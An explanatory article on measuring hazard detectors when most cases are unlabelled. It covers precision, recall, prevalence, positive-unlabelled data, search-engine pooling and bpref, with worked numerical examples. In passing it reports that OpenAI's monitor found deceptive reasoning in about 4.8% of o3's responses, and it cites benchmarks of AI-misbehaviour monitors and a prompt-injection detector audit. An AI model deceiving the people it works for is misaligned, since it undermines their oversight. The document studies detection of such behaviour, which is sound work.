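# Evaluating detectors of rare hazardous behaviour when most cases are unlabelled

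## Rare events, detectors and the cases nobody has judged

A hazard detector is a program that reads cases one by one and picks out the few that may need attention. A case can be a conversation with a chatbot, a post on a social network, or the transcript of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools). The hazard can be a user who shows suicidal intent, a request for help with a weapon, or an agent that deceives the person it works for. The arithmetic is the same as for the screening tests doctors have long used to look for rare diseases.

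People who rely on a detector want to know how often its alarms are right and how many hazards it misses. A full answer requires a verdict on every case, which nobody has for rare hazards. A company may have a million transcripts, of which its staff have judged a thousand. The rest are unlabelled, meaning that no one has judged them. Each may be hazardous or harmless, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat them before computing any score.

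These hazards are very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that about one in 2,100 outputs would violate its harassment policy (99.9534% would not). OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, even small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

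### Scores and thresholds

A detector scores each case for how likely it is to be hazardous, and flags every case that scores at or above a threshold. A flagged case may or may not be hazardous.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually visible example, the automatic image moderation on the social network Bluesky. Bluesky sends each image to a commercial classifier, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual categories. Published rules then turn those scores into decisions. For example, an image gets a self-harm label only if it scores at least 0.96 for self-harm. Systems differ in what they do after a flag. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, runs a small model that scans conversations for possible suicidal ideation, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. That model also flags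 fiction about suicide, so an evaluator needs to decide whether a short story is a hazard before counting cases.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more cases, so it catches more hazards and raises more false alarms. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky's system had missed, and 22 had scores between 0.55 and the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught at least some of those, but it would also have flagged any harmless posts with scores in the same range. It would not have helped with the other 14, because the scores that indicated unsafe content were in categories that the rules ignore. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it tested 22 language models as monitors of AI misbehaviour. For most of the models, a lower miss rate went with a higher false-alarm rate.

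### A million transcripts

An invented example illustrates the definitions. It has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 200 are hazardous. In practice nobody would know the number of hazardous transcripts, but fixing it here lets us compare every estimate with its true value.

At its default threshold the detector flags 1,000 transcripts, and 120 of them are hazardous. Every transcript then falls into one of four groups.

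| | Truly hazardous | Not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 true positives | 880 false positives | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 80 false negatives | 998,920 true negatives | 999,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

A positive is a case that truly is an instance of the hazard, and a negative is one that is not. A false positive is therefore a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. Four ratios follow from the table:

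- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 120 of 1,000, or 12%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of true positives that the detector flags: 120 of 200, or 60%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the detector flags: 880 of 999,800, or 0.088%. Medicine usually reports one minus this figure, under the name of specificity.
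- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 200 of 1,000,000, or 0.02%.

The list omits accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, because it can be high even when a detector finds nothing. At the default threshold the detector makes 960 errors in a million cases, so its accuracy is 99.904%. A program that flagged nothing would make only 200 errors and score 99.98%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about a model that reaches 99% accuracy without detecting any positives.

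The same detector can run at other thresholds. The table gives four settings, from strictest to loosest. Because only the threshold changes, each setting flags every case the stricter ones flag, plus others.

| Flagged | True positives | False positives | Missed | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 164 | 72% | 18% | 0.0014% |
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 40% | 40% | 0.012% |
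| 1,000 (default) | 120 | 880 | 80 | 12% | 60% | 0.088% |
| 5,000 | 168 | 4,832 | 32 | 3.4% | 84% | 0.48% |

As recall rises, each additional hazardous transcript takes more flags to find. Going from 50 flags to 200 adds 44 hazardous transcripts among 150 new flags, a yield of 29%. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 adds 48 among 4,000, a yield of 1.2%. The best row to choose depends on what a flag does. A reasonable operator might accept the last row if a flag only puts a helpline number on the screen, but if a flag closes someone's account, even the 14 wrong flags out of 50 in the first row could be too many.

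### Why precision depends on prevalence

A short derivation shows that precision depends as much on the pool of cases as on the detector.

Let there be $N$ cases with prevalence $\pi$, and let the detector have recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$. The pool holds $\pi N$ positives, of which the detector flags $R\pi N$. It holds $(1-\pi)N$ negatives, of which the detector flags $F(1-\pi)N$. Precision is the flagged positives divided by everything flagged, and $N$ cancels:

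$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

At the default threshold, $\pi R$ is 0.0002 × 0.6 = 0.00012 and $(1-\pi)F$ is 0.00088. Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.12, which agrees with the count. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, from the medical literature, derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

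The formula is easier to feel in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

Before the detector runs, the odds that a given transcript is hazardous are 1 to 4,999. A flag multiplies those odds by $R/F$, which is about 680 at the default. Because the odds start so low, this raises them only to 120 to 880.

*Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 999 of the 99,900 who are well, so about 9% of those it flags have the disease. A detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 198 hazardous and 9,998 harmless transcripts in the pool of a million, for a precision of 1.9%. Its 1% false positive rate is about seven times too high to reach even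 the default's 12% precision on this pool.

It follows that a precision figure does not travel from one pool to another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a detector from finance, which scans the price of stock-index futures for the sudden moves that follow scheduled economic announcements. Official calendars show which detections were real. They ran the one detector on three pools of dates:

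| Pool | Prevalence | Detections | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Averaging the precision of the first two pools would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the third. The formula, using the third pool's own prevalence and recall, gave 17.7%. The detector's false positive rate was about 36%, which is very poor, but it looked perfect on the Federal Reserve's dates because that pool had no negatives to flag by mistake.

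The same caution applies to published figures for AI monitors. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%, and OpenAI found such reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from its model o3. If the monitor was tested on traffic with that prevalence, its false positive rate would be about 1%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision on the million transcripts would fall below 2%.

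Recall and false positive rate are steadier than precision when prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable for practical purposes, but acknowledges that study design and the make-up of the population can shift them. In Huang and colleagues' own counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve's dates and about two-thirds in the other two pools. The formula is exact for any pool when it is calculated with that pool's own numbers.

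### An identity with two unknowns

A shorter relation matters even more when most cases have no label. The true positives, as a share of all cases, equal the share flagged times precision. They also equal prevalence times recall. Setting the two products equal gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{share flagged}}$$

At the default, this is 0.6 × 0.0002 / 0.001 = 0.12. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses this form of the relation to connect recall to what an audit can observe.

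An operator always knows the share of cases flagged, and can learn precision by judging those cases. Multiplying the two gives 0.00012, which equals recall times prevalence, but the flagged cases alone can't be used to work out either one. The same product fits a recall of 60% with 200 hazardous transcripts, 6% with 2,000, or 100% with 120. A team that has checked every alert therefore still can't tell from those checks whether its detector catches every hazardous transcript or misses most of them.

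The identity can also be rearranged to give prevalence. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often rare failures occur, does this by multiplying precision by the share of cases flagged and dividing by recall. This works only if precision and recall stay the same in the new population, which, according to *SCARCE*, should happen when harmless cases score far from the threshold. When the hazard is rare and many harmless cases score near the threshold, as in the worked example, precision changes with the prevalence being estimated.

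### Where labels come from

Some labels come from outside the detector, as when a user complains, a victim contacts the company, or an investigator traces an incident back to a transcript. Such reports can reveal hazards that the detector missed, but they almost never provide negative labels, because people have little reason to report a harmless conversation. Appeals are an exception, since people whose posts were removed have reason to point out false alarms. On Bluesky, where moderators mostly see content that was reported or surfaced by some process, posts labelled "rude" had waited a median of 8.4 days for that label.

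Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) prove in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that the number of confirmed reports about content left up is a lower bound on the number of misses, whoever sends the reports. The bound holds if each report concerns a different item and the platform judges it by the same evidence and standard as before. If some share of the confirmations is mistaken, subtracting that share corrects the bound. Uneven reporting makes the bound looser but cannot turn it into an overestimate. The reports do not show how far the true number lies above the bound.

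Other labels come from staff who review the detector's alerts and decide which are real. Teams that have to act on alerts do this anyway, and at a precision of 12%, about one in eight flagged cases is a real hazard. Doctors also follow up mainly on flagged cases, but for a stronger reason. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that performing a more invasive definitive test alongside the ordinary one is often unfeasible or unethical. For instance, the result of a cardiac stress test does not always justify threading a catheter into the heart.

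The remaining source is a random audit, in which people judge cases drawn at random, regardless of score. Singh and colleagues used both alert review and a random audit to evaluate a service that flags posts on Bluesky, and the two methods gave very different impressions of how well it worked. In a sample of 1,000 flagged posts, human judges agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. That sample was split equally among nine kinds of harm, and weighting each kind by how often the service flagged it in 2025 would put precision nearer 95%. In 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network, the judges found 27 unsafe ones, of which the service had flagged 6, for a recall of 22%. The judges put 17 of the 27 in categories that Bluesky leaves largely to human moderators, and the service had flagged none of those 17.

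With only 27 positives, a standard 95% interval for that recall runs from about 9% to 42%. Random audits are even harder when hazards are rarer. A random audit of 1,000 of the million transcripts would contain no hazardous ones about 82% of the time.

### Two labelling situations

Real evaluations mix these sources. Two simplified situations, both at the default threshold of the worked example, keep their effects apart.

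In the incident-report situation, outside reports have identified 50 of the 200 hazardous transcripts, and nobody has judged any of the other transcripts. The 50 are assumed to be a random quarter of the hazardous transcripts, so on average 30 of them are flagged and 20 are not. This assumption is generous, because real reports over-represent hazards that people notice.

In the alert-review situation, staff have judged all 1,000 flagged transcripts and no unflagged one.

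| | Incident-report situation | Alert-review situation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positives | 50 | 120 |
| Labelled negatives | 0 | 880 |
| Unlabelled cases | 999,950 | 999,000 |
| Hidden positives among the unlabelled | 150 | 80 |

A hidden positive is an unlabelled case that is actually positive. In the incident-report situation, the detector flagged about 90 of the 150 hidden positives and left about 60 unflagged. In the alert-review situation, the detector flagged none of the 80 hidden positives, and all of them scored lower than every positive that the staff found.

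Neither set of labels is enough to fill in the four-way table of true and false positives and negatives. In machine learning, data like those in the incident-report situation are called "positive-unlabelled", and there is a literature on training detectors from them. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 articles from that literature and pointed out that many standard measures cannot be calculated precisely without full labels. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) makes the stronger claim that, with positive labels alone, one cannot directly estimate the common measures even roughly. The missing quantity is the share of unlabelled cases that are positive, which is 0.015% in the incident-report situation and 0.008% in the alert-review situation. These small shares amount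 to 150 and 80 of the 200 positive cases, respectively.

So what should an evaluator do with the rest? Researchers and operators have given five answers:

- Count every unlabelled case as a negative, which *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* describes as a common approach.
- Leave the unlabelled cases out and compute the scores from the judged cases alone.
- Correct the scores by calculation, with an assumption about how the labelled positives relate to the hidden ones, in the line of work to which *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) belongs.
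- Draw a random sample of the unflagged cases, have people judge it, and estimate from it how many positives the detector missed.
- Send cases to panels of experts, or to language models acting as graders, and treat their combined judgement as the truth.

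## Counting unlabelled cases as negatives

An evaluator who counts every unlabelled case as a negative can fill in the whole four-way table, because every transcript without a positive label is treated as harmless. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption: whatever the records don't list as true is false. For example, a traveller who finds no nine o'clock flight in a timetable can conclude that there isn't one. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out that medical records usually list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, so a patient whose record doesn't mention diabetes may still have it. The survey calls the assumption naive and obviously untrue, but acknowledges that people often use it in practice.

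Counting unlabelled cases as negatives is reasonable when a hazard is rare, because nearly all of them are negative. Calling every unlabelled transcript harmless is correct 99.985% of the time in the incident-report situation and 99.992% in the alert-review situation. People who read all million transcripts could easily make more mistakes. In *Towards Improved Illicit Node Detection with Positive-Unlabelled Learning*, a study of criminal accounts on blockchains, Luo, Poursafaei and Liu (2023) accept the assumption as workable where most accounts are not illicit.

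With this practice, a team also scores every detector on the same million cases, and nobody has to decide which cases to exclude. It needs no new labels, so the team can score later detectors on the same data with almost no extra work.

If the positive labels are correct, counting unlabelled cases as negatives can make real hazards look like false alarms but never the reverse, so measured precision can't exceed true precision. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* provides formulas for correcting scores computed this way, but still advises researchers to report the uncorrected scores alongside the corrected ones.

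### Pooling in information retrieval

This practice has been used longest in the evaluation of search engines. Researchers test a search engine on a collection of documents, a list of topics, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which topic. According to *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023), the first collections were small enough for people to judge every document for every topic. Larger collections made that impossible. Judging a random sample would not have worked either because, as *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains, so few documents are relevant to any one topic that a sample small enough to judge would be expected to contain none.

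Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen suggested a way round this, which became known as pooling. Many search engines each return a ranked list of documents for a topic. The organisers take the top documents from every list, perhaps the first 100, merge them into one pool, and ask people to judge everything in it. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) credits TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, with first putting pooling into practice. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that standard evaluation tools now treat unjudged documents as not relevant. Researchers have proposed other ways to choose which documents to judge, but none is as widely used as taking a fixed number from the top of each list, according to *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022).

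Pooling is alert review with many detectors instead of one. Its defenders argue that if the search systems are different enough, a relevant document missed by one good system will probably rank high in another. Evidence from the TREC-8 collection supports this argument. When researchers removed the relevant documents that only a given automatic system had found, that system's scores hardly changed. This is probably because the pool also included searches guided by people, which had already found most of the relevant documents.

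The argument is weaker for a system that did not contribute to the pool, because anything that only it finds is counted as a mistake. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested this on six families of search models. For each family in turn, it counted the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order: ten on a collection about COVID-19, eight on one of financial questions, one on a third collection, and none on a fourth, where the families found much the same documents. A company that runs a single hazard detector has only that detector's results in its pool, so it lacks the variety that makes pooling defensible.

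### The worked example under both kinds of labels

Here is the million-transcript example at its default threshold, first with the true counts and then with every unlabelled transcript counted as harmless.

| | Truth | Incident reports | Alert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 30 | 120 |
| False positives | 880 | 970 | 880 |
| False negatives | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 998,920 | 998,980 | 999,000 |
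| Precision | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0.088% | 0.097% | 0.088% |

When incident reports serve as the labels, the 90 hazardous transcripts that the detector flagged but nobody reported count as false alarms, so measured precision is 30 in 1,000. A manager who trusted that figure would expect staff to read 33 alerts for every real hazard, but they would actually read about eight.

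Measured recall is correct on average because the 50 known hazards are a random quarter of all 200, so the detector should catch about the same share of them as of the rest. With only 50 known hazards, though, a measured recall of 60% has a standard 95% interval of about 46% to 74%.

With alert review, measured precision is correct because staff checked every flag. But the only hazards on record are the ones the detector flagged, so measured recall is 120 out of 120, and the 80 hazards it missed are counted as true negatives. Measured recall would still be perfect if the detector had missed thousands.

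### Measured precision is true precision times label frequency

The fall from 12% to 3% in the incident-report situation follows a general rule. Label frequency, written $c$, is the share of true positives that are labelled positive, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. The rule assumes that the labelled positives are *selected completely at random*, which Bekker and Davis define as every positive having the same chance $c$ of being labelled, whatever its characteristics.

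As before, let there be $N$ cases with prevalence $\pi$, and a detector with recall $R$. Let $q$ be the share of cases it flags. It flags $R\pi N$ positives, of which an average of $cR\pi N$ have labels. Only those count as true positives, while the number of flags remains $qN$. So, on average,

$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{cR\pi N}{qN} = c \times \frac{R\pi}{q} = c \times \text{precision}$$

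In the example, 0.25 × 12% = 3%. The recall calculation divides the labelled positives that the detector flagged, $cR\pi N$, by all the labelled positives, $c\pi N$. The $c$ cancels, leaving $R$.

Prevalence does not affect the size of the error. If the hazard were ten times rarer, there would be a tenth as many hidden positives, but also a tenth as many true positives overall, so the evaluator would miscount the same share of them. The fact that nearly all unlabelled cases are negative therefore does not make the precision estimate more accurate.

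Measured precision also has an upper limit. A perfect detector flags every positive and nothing else, so its measured precision equals the label frequency. If a quarter of the hazards are labelled, no detector can be expected to score above 25%.

Chest X-ray reports show how low this ceiling on measured precision can be, even when specialists write the labels. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-read images from a public data set and compared their findings with the original reports. Among images in which either radiologist saw a definite or probable enlarged heart, 43.8% of the reports did not mention one. Accepting either radiologist's opinion is a generous standard and raises that share. Taken at face value, the figure means that a detector that agreed perfectly with the radiologists would have a measured precision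 of only 56% if its evaluator counted every unmentioned finding as absent.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect on a data set of 2.9 million Ethereum accounts, of which 1,165 are labelled illicit. They relabelled some of the illicit accounts as normal, trained two standard classifiers, and scored each one twice, once with the relabelled accounts counted as normal and once with their true labels. As they relabelled more accounts, the gap between measured and true precision grew, while the gap in recall stayed much smaller. Luo and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that the labels in the Ethereum data are random. But they chose which accounts to relabel at random, so the gap in recall was bound to stay small, and the experiment can't show whether the illicit accounts already labelled resemble those not yet found.

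In the same study, Luo and colleagues followed earlier work in pairing the 1,165 illicit accounts with 1,165 random unlabelled ones, which they counted as normal. Such a small sample would contain very few unidentified illicit accounts, so the label frequency within the test set is close to 100% and measured precision is nearly right for that set. One of their classifiers reached 93.7% precision and 89.3% recall. But half of the accounts in that set are illicit, a much higher share than among all 2.9 million accounts. With the same recall and false positive rate across all 2.9 million, and only the known illicit accounts counted as hits, precision would fall to about 0.6%.

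### Why the false positive rate hardly moves

Using the incident-report labels divides precision by four but raises the false positive rate only from 0.088% to 0.097%. Both changes come from 90 transcripts, the hidden positives that the detector flagged, which these labels count as false positives. This cuts the number of true positives by three-quarters, from 120 to 30, but raises the number of false positives by only a tenth, from 880 to 970. The denominator of the false positive rate, about a million, barely changes.

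*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* expresses this as a mixture. Let $h$ be the share of unlabelled cases that are positive and $F$ the true false positive rate. When the labelled positives are a random sample, the detector flags hidden positives at the rate $R$ and negatives at the rate $F$, so

$$\text{measured false positive rate} = (1-h)F + hR$$

When $h$ is 0.00015 and $R$ is 0.6, the second term adds 0.009 percentage points. The error cannot exceed $h$, so it is small in absolute terms when the hazard is rare.

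For the same reason, counting unlabelled cases as negatives barely changes the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when few of them are positive. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. If a tenth of the unlabelled cases are positive, a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86. At the 0.015% of the worked example, the difference is less than 0.0001. In experiments on 12 public data sets, *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* found much larger errors in the area under the precision-recall curve. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, report that performance estimates from such data in biomedicine can be "wildly inaccurate".

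A small absolute error can still be a large relative one. At stricter thresholds more of the flags are real hazards, so hidden positives make up more of the apparent false alarms. These are the incident-report figures at all four settings:

| Flagged | True precision | Measured precision | True false positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 18% | 0.0014% | 0.0041% |
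| 200 | 40% | 10% | 0.012% | 0.018% |
| 1,000 (default) | 12% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.097% |
| 5,000 | 3.4% | 0.84% | 0.48% | 0.50% |

Precision falls by a factor of four in every row. The false positive rate is nearly right in the last row but almost three times its true value in the first. For a rare hazard, the relative overstatement of the false positive rate is roughly $(1-c)$ times the odds that a flag is correct. That is 0.75 × 120/880, or 10%, at the default threshold, and 0.75 × 36/14, or 193%, at the strictest.

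This matters for AI guardrails, whose developers now report extremely low false positive rates. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail that scores a language model's answers for safety as the model writes them. The developers tested it on five data sets of ordinary questions, including school mathematics and programming exercises, and counted every flag as a false positive. The guardrail flagged 0.04% of answers from one model and 0.01% from another. The developers acknowledge that nobody had fully checked these data sets for unsafe material and that the rates may be slightly too high. At a rate of 0.01%, however, one unsafe answer in every 10,000 could account for all the flags.

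Data sets labelled benign can contain hazardous cases. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a detector of malicious instructions aimed at AI systems that use tools. In a sample of eight records, one labelled benign was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. The detector had correctly flagged it, but the scoring counted the flag as a false positive. The paper notes that eight records are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

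### The direction of the error depends on how the labels arose

The two labelling situations are extreme cases of one pattern. Let $a$ be the share of flagged positives that have a label, and $b$ the share of unflagged positives that do. Counting every unlabelled case as negative then gives

$$\text{measured precision} = a \times \text{precision}, \qquad \text{measured recall} = \frac{aR}{aR + b(1-R)}$$

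Random incident reports make $a$ and $b$ equal, so recall is right and precision is too low. Complete alert review makes $a$ equal to one and $b$ equal to zero, so precision is right and recall is always 100%. Most real evaluations fall somewhere in between:

| Source of labels | $a$ | $b$ | Measured precision (true: 12%) | Measured recall (true: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random incident reports | 25% | 25% | 3% | 60% |
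| Complete alert review | 100% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| Complete alert review plus reports of a quarter of the misses | 100% | 25% | 12% | 86% |
| Reports mostly about hazards the detector missed | 10% | 40% | 1.2% | 27% |

The third row describes a company that reviews all its alerts and also hears about some of the hazards the detector missed. Adding these reports brings measured recall closer to the truth but leaves it 26 points too high. The last row could arise if staff dealt with flagged cases before anyone was harmed, so that most complaints were about unflagged cases. The detector would then look far worse on both measures than it is.

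An evaluator can't correct for any of this without knowing $a$ and $b$. A measured precision of 3% could mean a true precision of 12% with 25% of the flagged hazards labelled, 3% with all of them labelled, or 60% with 5% labelled. Formulas can undo the bias when the label frequency is known and hazards are labelled at random. Counting unlabelled cases as negatives may or may not also change which detector scores best.

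### What researchers do in practice

Saunders and Freitas reviewed how researchers tested their classifiers in 51 articles published between 2002 and 2021. In 42 of them, the researchers avoided the problem by starting with fully labelled data, hiding some of the positives among the negatives for training, and keeping the true labels for the test. This gives exact scores, but it assumes that a method that does well on artificially hidden labels will also do well on real unlabelled data. Only 12 articles used real positive-unlabelled data, and three of those also used artificially hidden labels.

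The most common score, reported in 37 of the 51 articles, was the F-measure, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Five of those 37 articles used only real positive-unlabelled data, and none of the five noted that its F-measure was an estimate that depended on the labels being random. Accuracy was the second most common metric, reported in 19 articles. Eight articles reported AUC, seven recall and five precision.

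Saunders and Freitas recommend reporting the F-measure along with separate precision and recall. They consider precision more important when each flagged case leads to an expensive follow-up, such as a laboratory experiment, and recall more important when a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in fraud detection. They also advise researchers to rely less on accuracy.

The worked example supports this advice. The true F-measure at the default threshold is 20%. Incident-report labels give 5.7%, which is low enough to prompt questions. Alert-review labels give 21.4%, which is close to the truth even though they overstate recall by 40 points. Accuracy is useless here because it stays between 99.90% and 99.92% whichever labels the evaluator uses. Reporting recall separately would show the suspicious 100%, but the evaluator would still need labels from outside the alert queue to estimate recall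 better.

Saunders and Freitas's count stops at 2021, and the evidence since then is piecemeal. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that many methods still need data with true negative labels to choose between versions of a model. They call this unrealistic, because anyone who had such labels could train an ordinary classifier. Researchers in this field therefore often rely on labels that an operator wouldn't have, rather than counting unlabelled cases as negatives.

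Some recent applied papers reject this practice. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) tries to predict which chemical compounds can be made. It does not compute precision directly, because a compound that nobody has made yet may still be possible, and uses a correction instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which looks for illicit massage businesses in location data, considers standard precision, recall and F-measure invalid because an apparent false alarm may be an illicit business that nobody has identified. It instead hides 20% of the known illicit cases among the unlabelled ones and checks how highly the detector ranks them. One of its measures still partly relies on the closed-world assumption, because it treats the hidden cases as the only targets. Any undiscovered illicit business that ranks above them therefore lowers the detector's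 score.

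## Leaving unlabelled cases out

An evaluator who doesn't want to call unread transcripts harmless can drop them and compute every score from the cases people have judged. This keeps 1,000 of the million transcripts in the alert-review situation and 50 in the incident-report situation.

Leaving unlabelled cases out is attractive because the evaluator makes no claim about cases nobody has read. It adds no wrong labels, whereas counting those cases as negatives mislabels every hidden positive.

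Alert-review labels still give the correct precision of 12%. They also give the correct precision at the stricter thresholds (40% at 200 flags and 72% at 50), because the 1,000 reviewed transcripts include every transcript that those thresholds flag. These labels are enough for a manager who wants to know how much of the reviewers' time goes on false alarms.

Judged cases can also support a fair comparison between detectors if staff have judged each detector's alerts. Suppose they review 1,000 alerts from a second detector and find 90 hazardous transcripts, compared with 120 for the first. If $P$ is the unknown number of hazardous transcripts in the pool, the two recalls are $90/P$ and $120/P$. Their ratio is 0.75, whatever $P$ is. The second detector therefore catches three-quarters as many hazards as the first for the same number of alerts, even though the team knows neither recall.

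### Ranked lists with the gaps removed

Information retrieval has well-developed versions of this approach. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, found that the usual scores for search engines were not robust when the judgements missed many relevant documents. They introduced a measure called bpref, for "binary preference", which uses only the judged documents and measures how often the engine ranks relevant ones above irrelevant ones.

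Let $m$ be the number of documents judged relevant to a topic and $k$ the number judged irrelevant. For the $i$-th relevant document on the engine's list, let $b_i$ be the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above it. Then

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\min(b_i, m)}{\min(m, k)}\right)$$

Each relevant document scores a full point if no document judged irrelevant is ranked above it, and each one that is lowers the score. *CO-Search* (2020), which describes a search engine for COVID-19 research, gives a version with $m$ alone in the denominator. The two versions agree whenever at least as many documents are judged irrelevant as relevant.

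In 2007 Sakai proposed a more general method, the condensed list. The evaluator deletes every unjudged document from the ranking and applies any ordinary measure to what remains. To compute average precision, for example, the evaluator takes the precision of the list down to each relevant document and averages the results.

Here is an invented list of eight documents, two of them unjudged, scored both ways. It contains every document judged for the topic.

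| Rank | Judgement | Precision so far, unjudged counted as irrelevant | Precision so far, unjudged removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | | |
| 2 | Relevant | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| 3 | None | | |
| 4 | Irrelevant | | |
| 5 | Relevant | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 6 | Relevant | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| 7 | Irrelevant | | |
| 8 | Irrelevant | | |
| | **Average precision** | **0.47** | **0.81** |

On the same list, bpref is 0.78. The true average precision depends on whether the documents at ranks 1 and 3 are relevant. It is 0.47 if neither is and 0.93 if both are. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes a third option, reporting such a range instead of a single score, and notes that all three options have drawbacks.

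Condensing can overrate a new engine that returns documents nobody has judged. If an engine put a hundred unjudged documents above the eight in the table, its condensed score would still be 0.81. That score is fair if the hundred are as good as the judged ones, but if they are junk, a searcher would give up before reaching anything useful. Likewise, a hazard detector can raise any number of false alarms on unread transcripts without lowering a score based only on judged ones.

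*CO-Search* describes bpref as roughly equal to the average precision that complete judgements would give. However, *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments* found that bpref drifts away from that value as more judgements are missing, although it still ranks search engines in a similar order. Bpref is therefore still useful for choosing between engines when many judgements are missing, but not for measuring how good an engine is.

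The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014), a set of lecture slides, cites experiments on cross-language search in which condensed lists were at least as robust as bpref. Missing judgements are harder to handle when they fall unevenly. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, used pooled judgements to build a less biased set automatically. This gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, especially when the human judgements were plentiful but heavily biased against some systems. Researchers still use bpref where judgements are scarce. *Structure-Preserving Graph Contrastive Learning for Mathematical Information Retrieval* (2026) uses it because people had judged only some of the formula pairs in its data.

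### What remains of the million transcripts

A search engine's judged documents normally include both relevant and irrelevant ones. The labels on hazardous transcripts may not offer such a mixture. At the default threshold, these counts remain once the evaluator has dropped every unlabelled transcript:

| | Truth | Alert review | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 120 | 30 |
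| False positives | 880 | 880 | 0 |
| False negatives | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| True negatives | 998,920 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99.91% | 0% | Undefined |

With alert review, measured recall is still 120 out of 120, as it was when the evaluator counted unlabelled cases as negatives. The 80 missed hazards are left out of the recall calculation either way. Measured specificity (one minus the false positive rate) falls to zero, because the only negatives left are the 880 false alarms.

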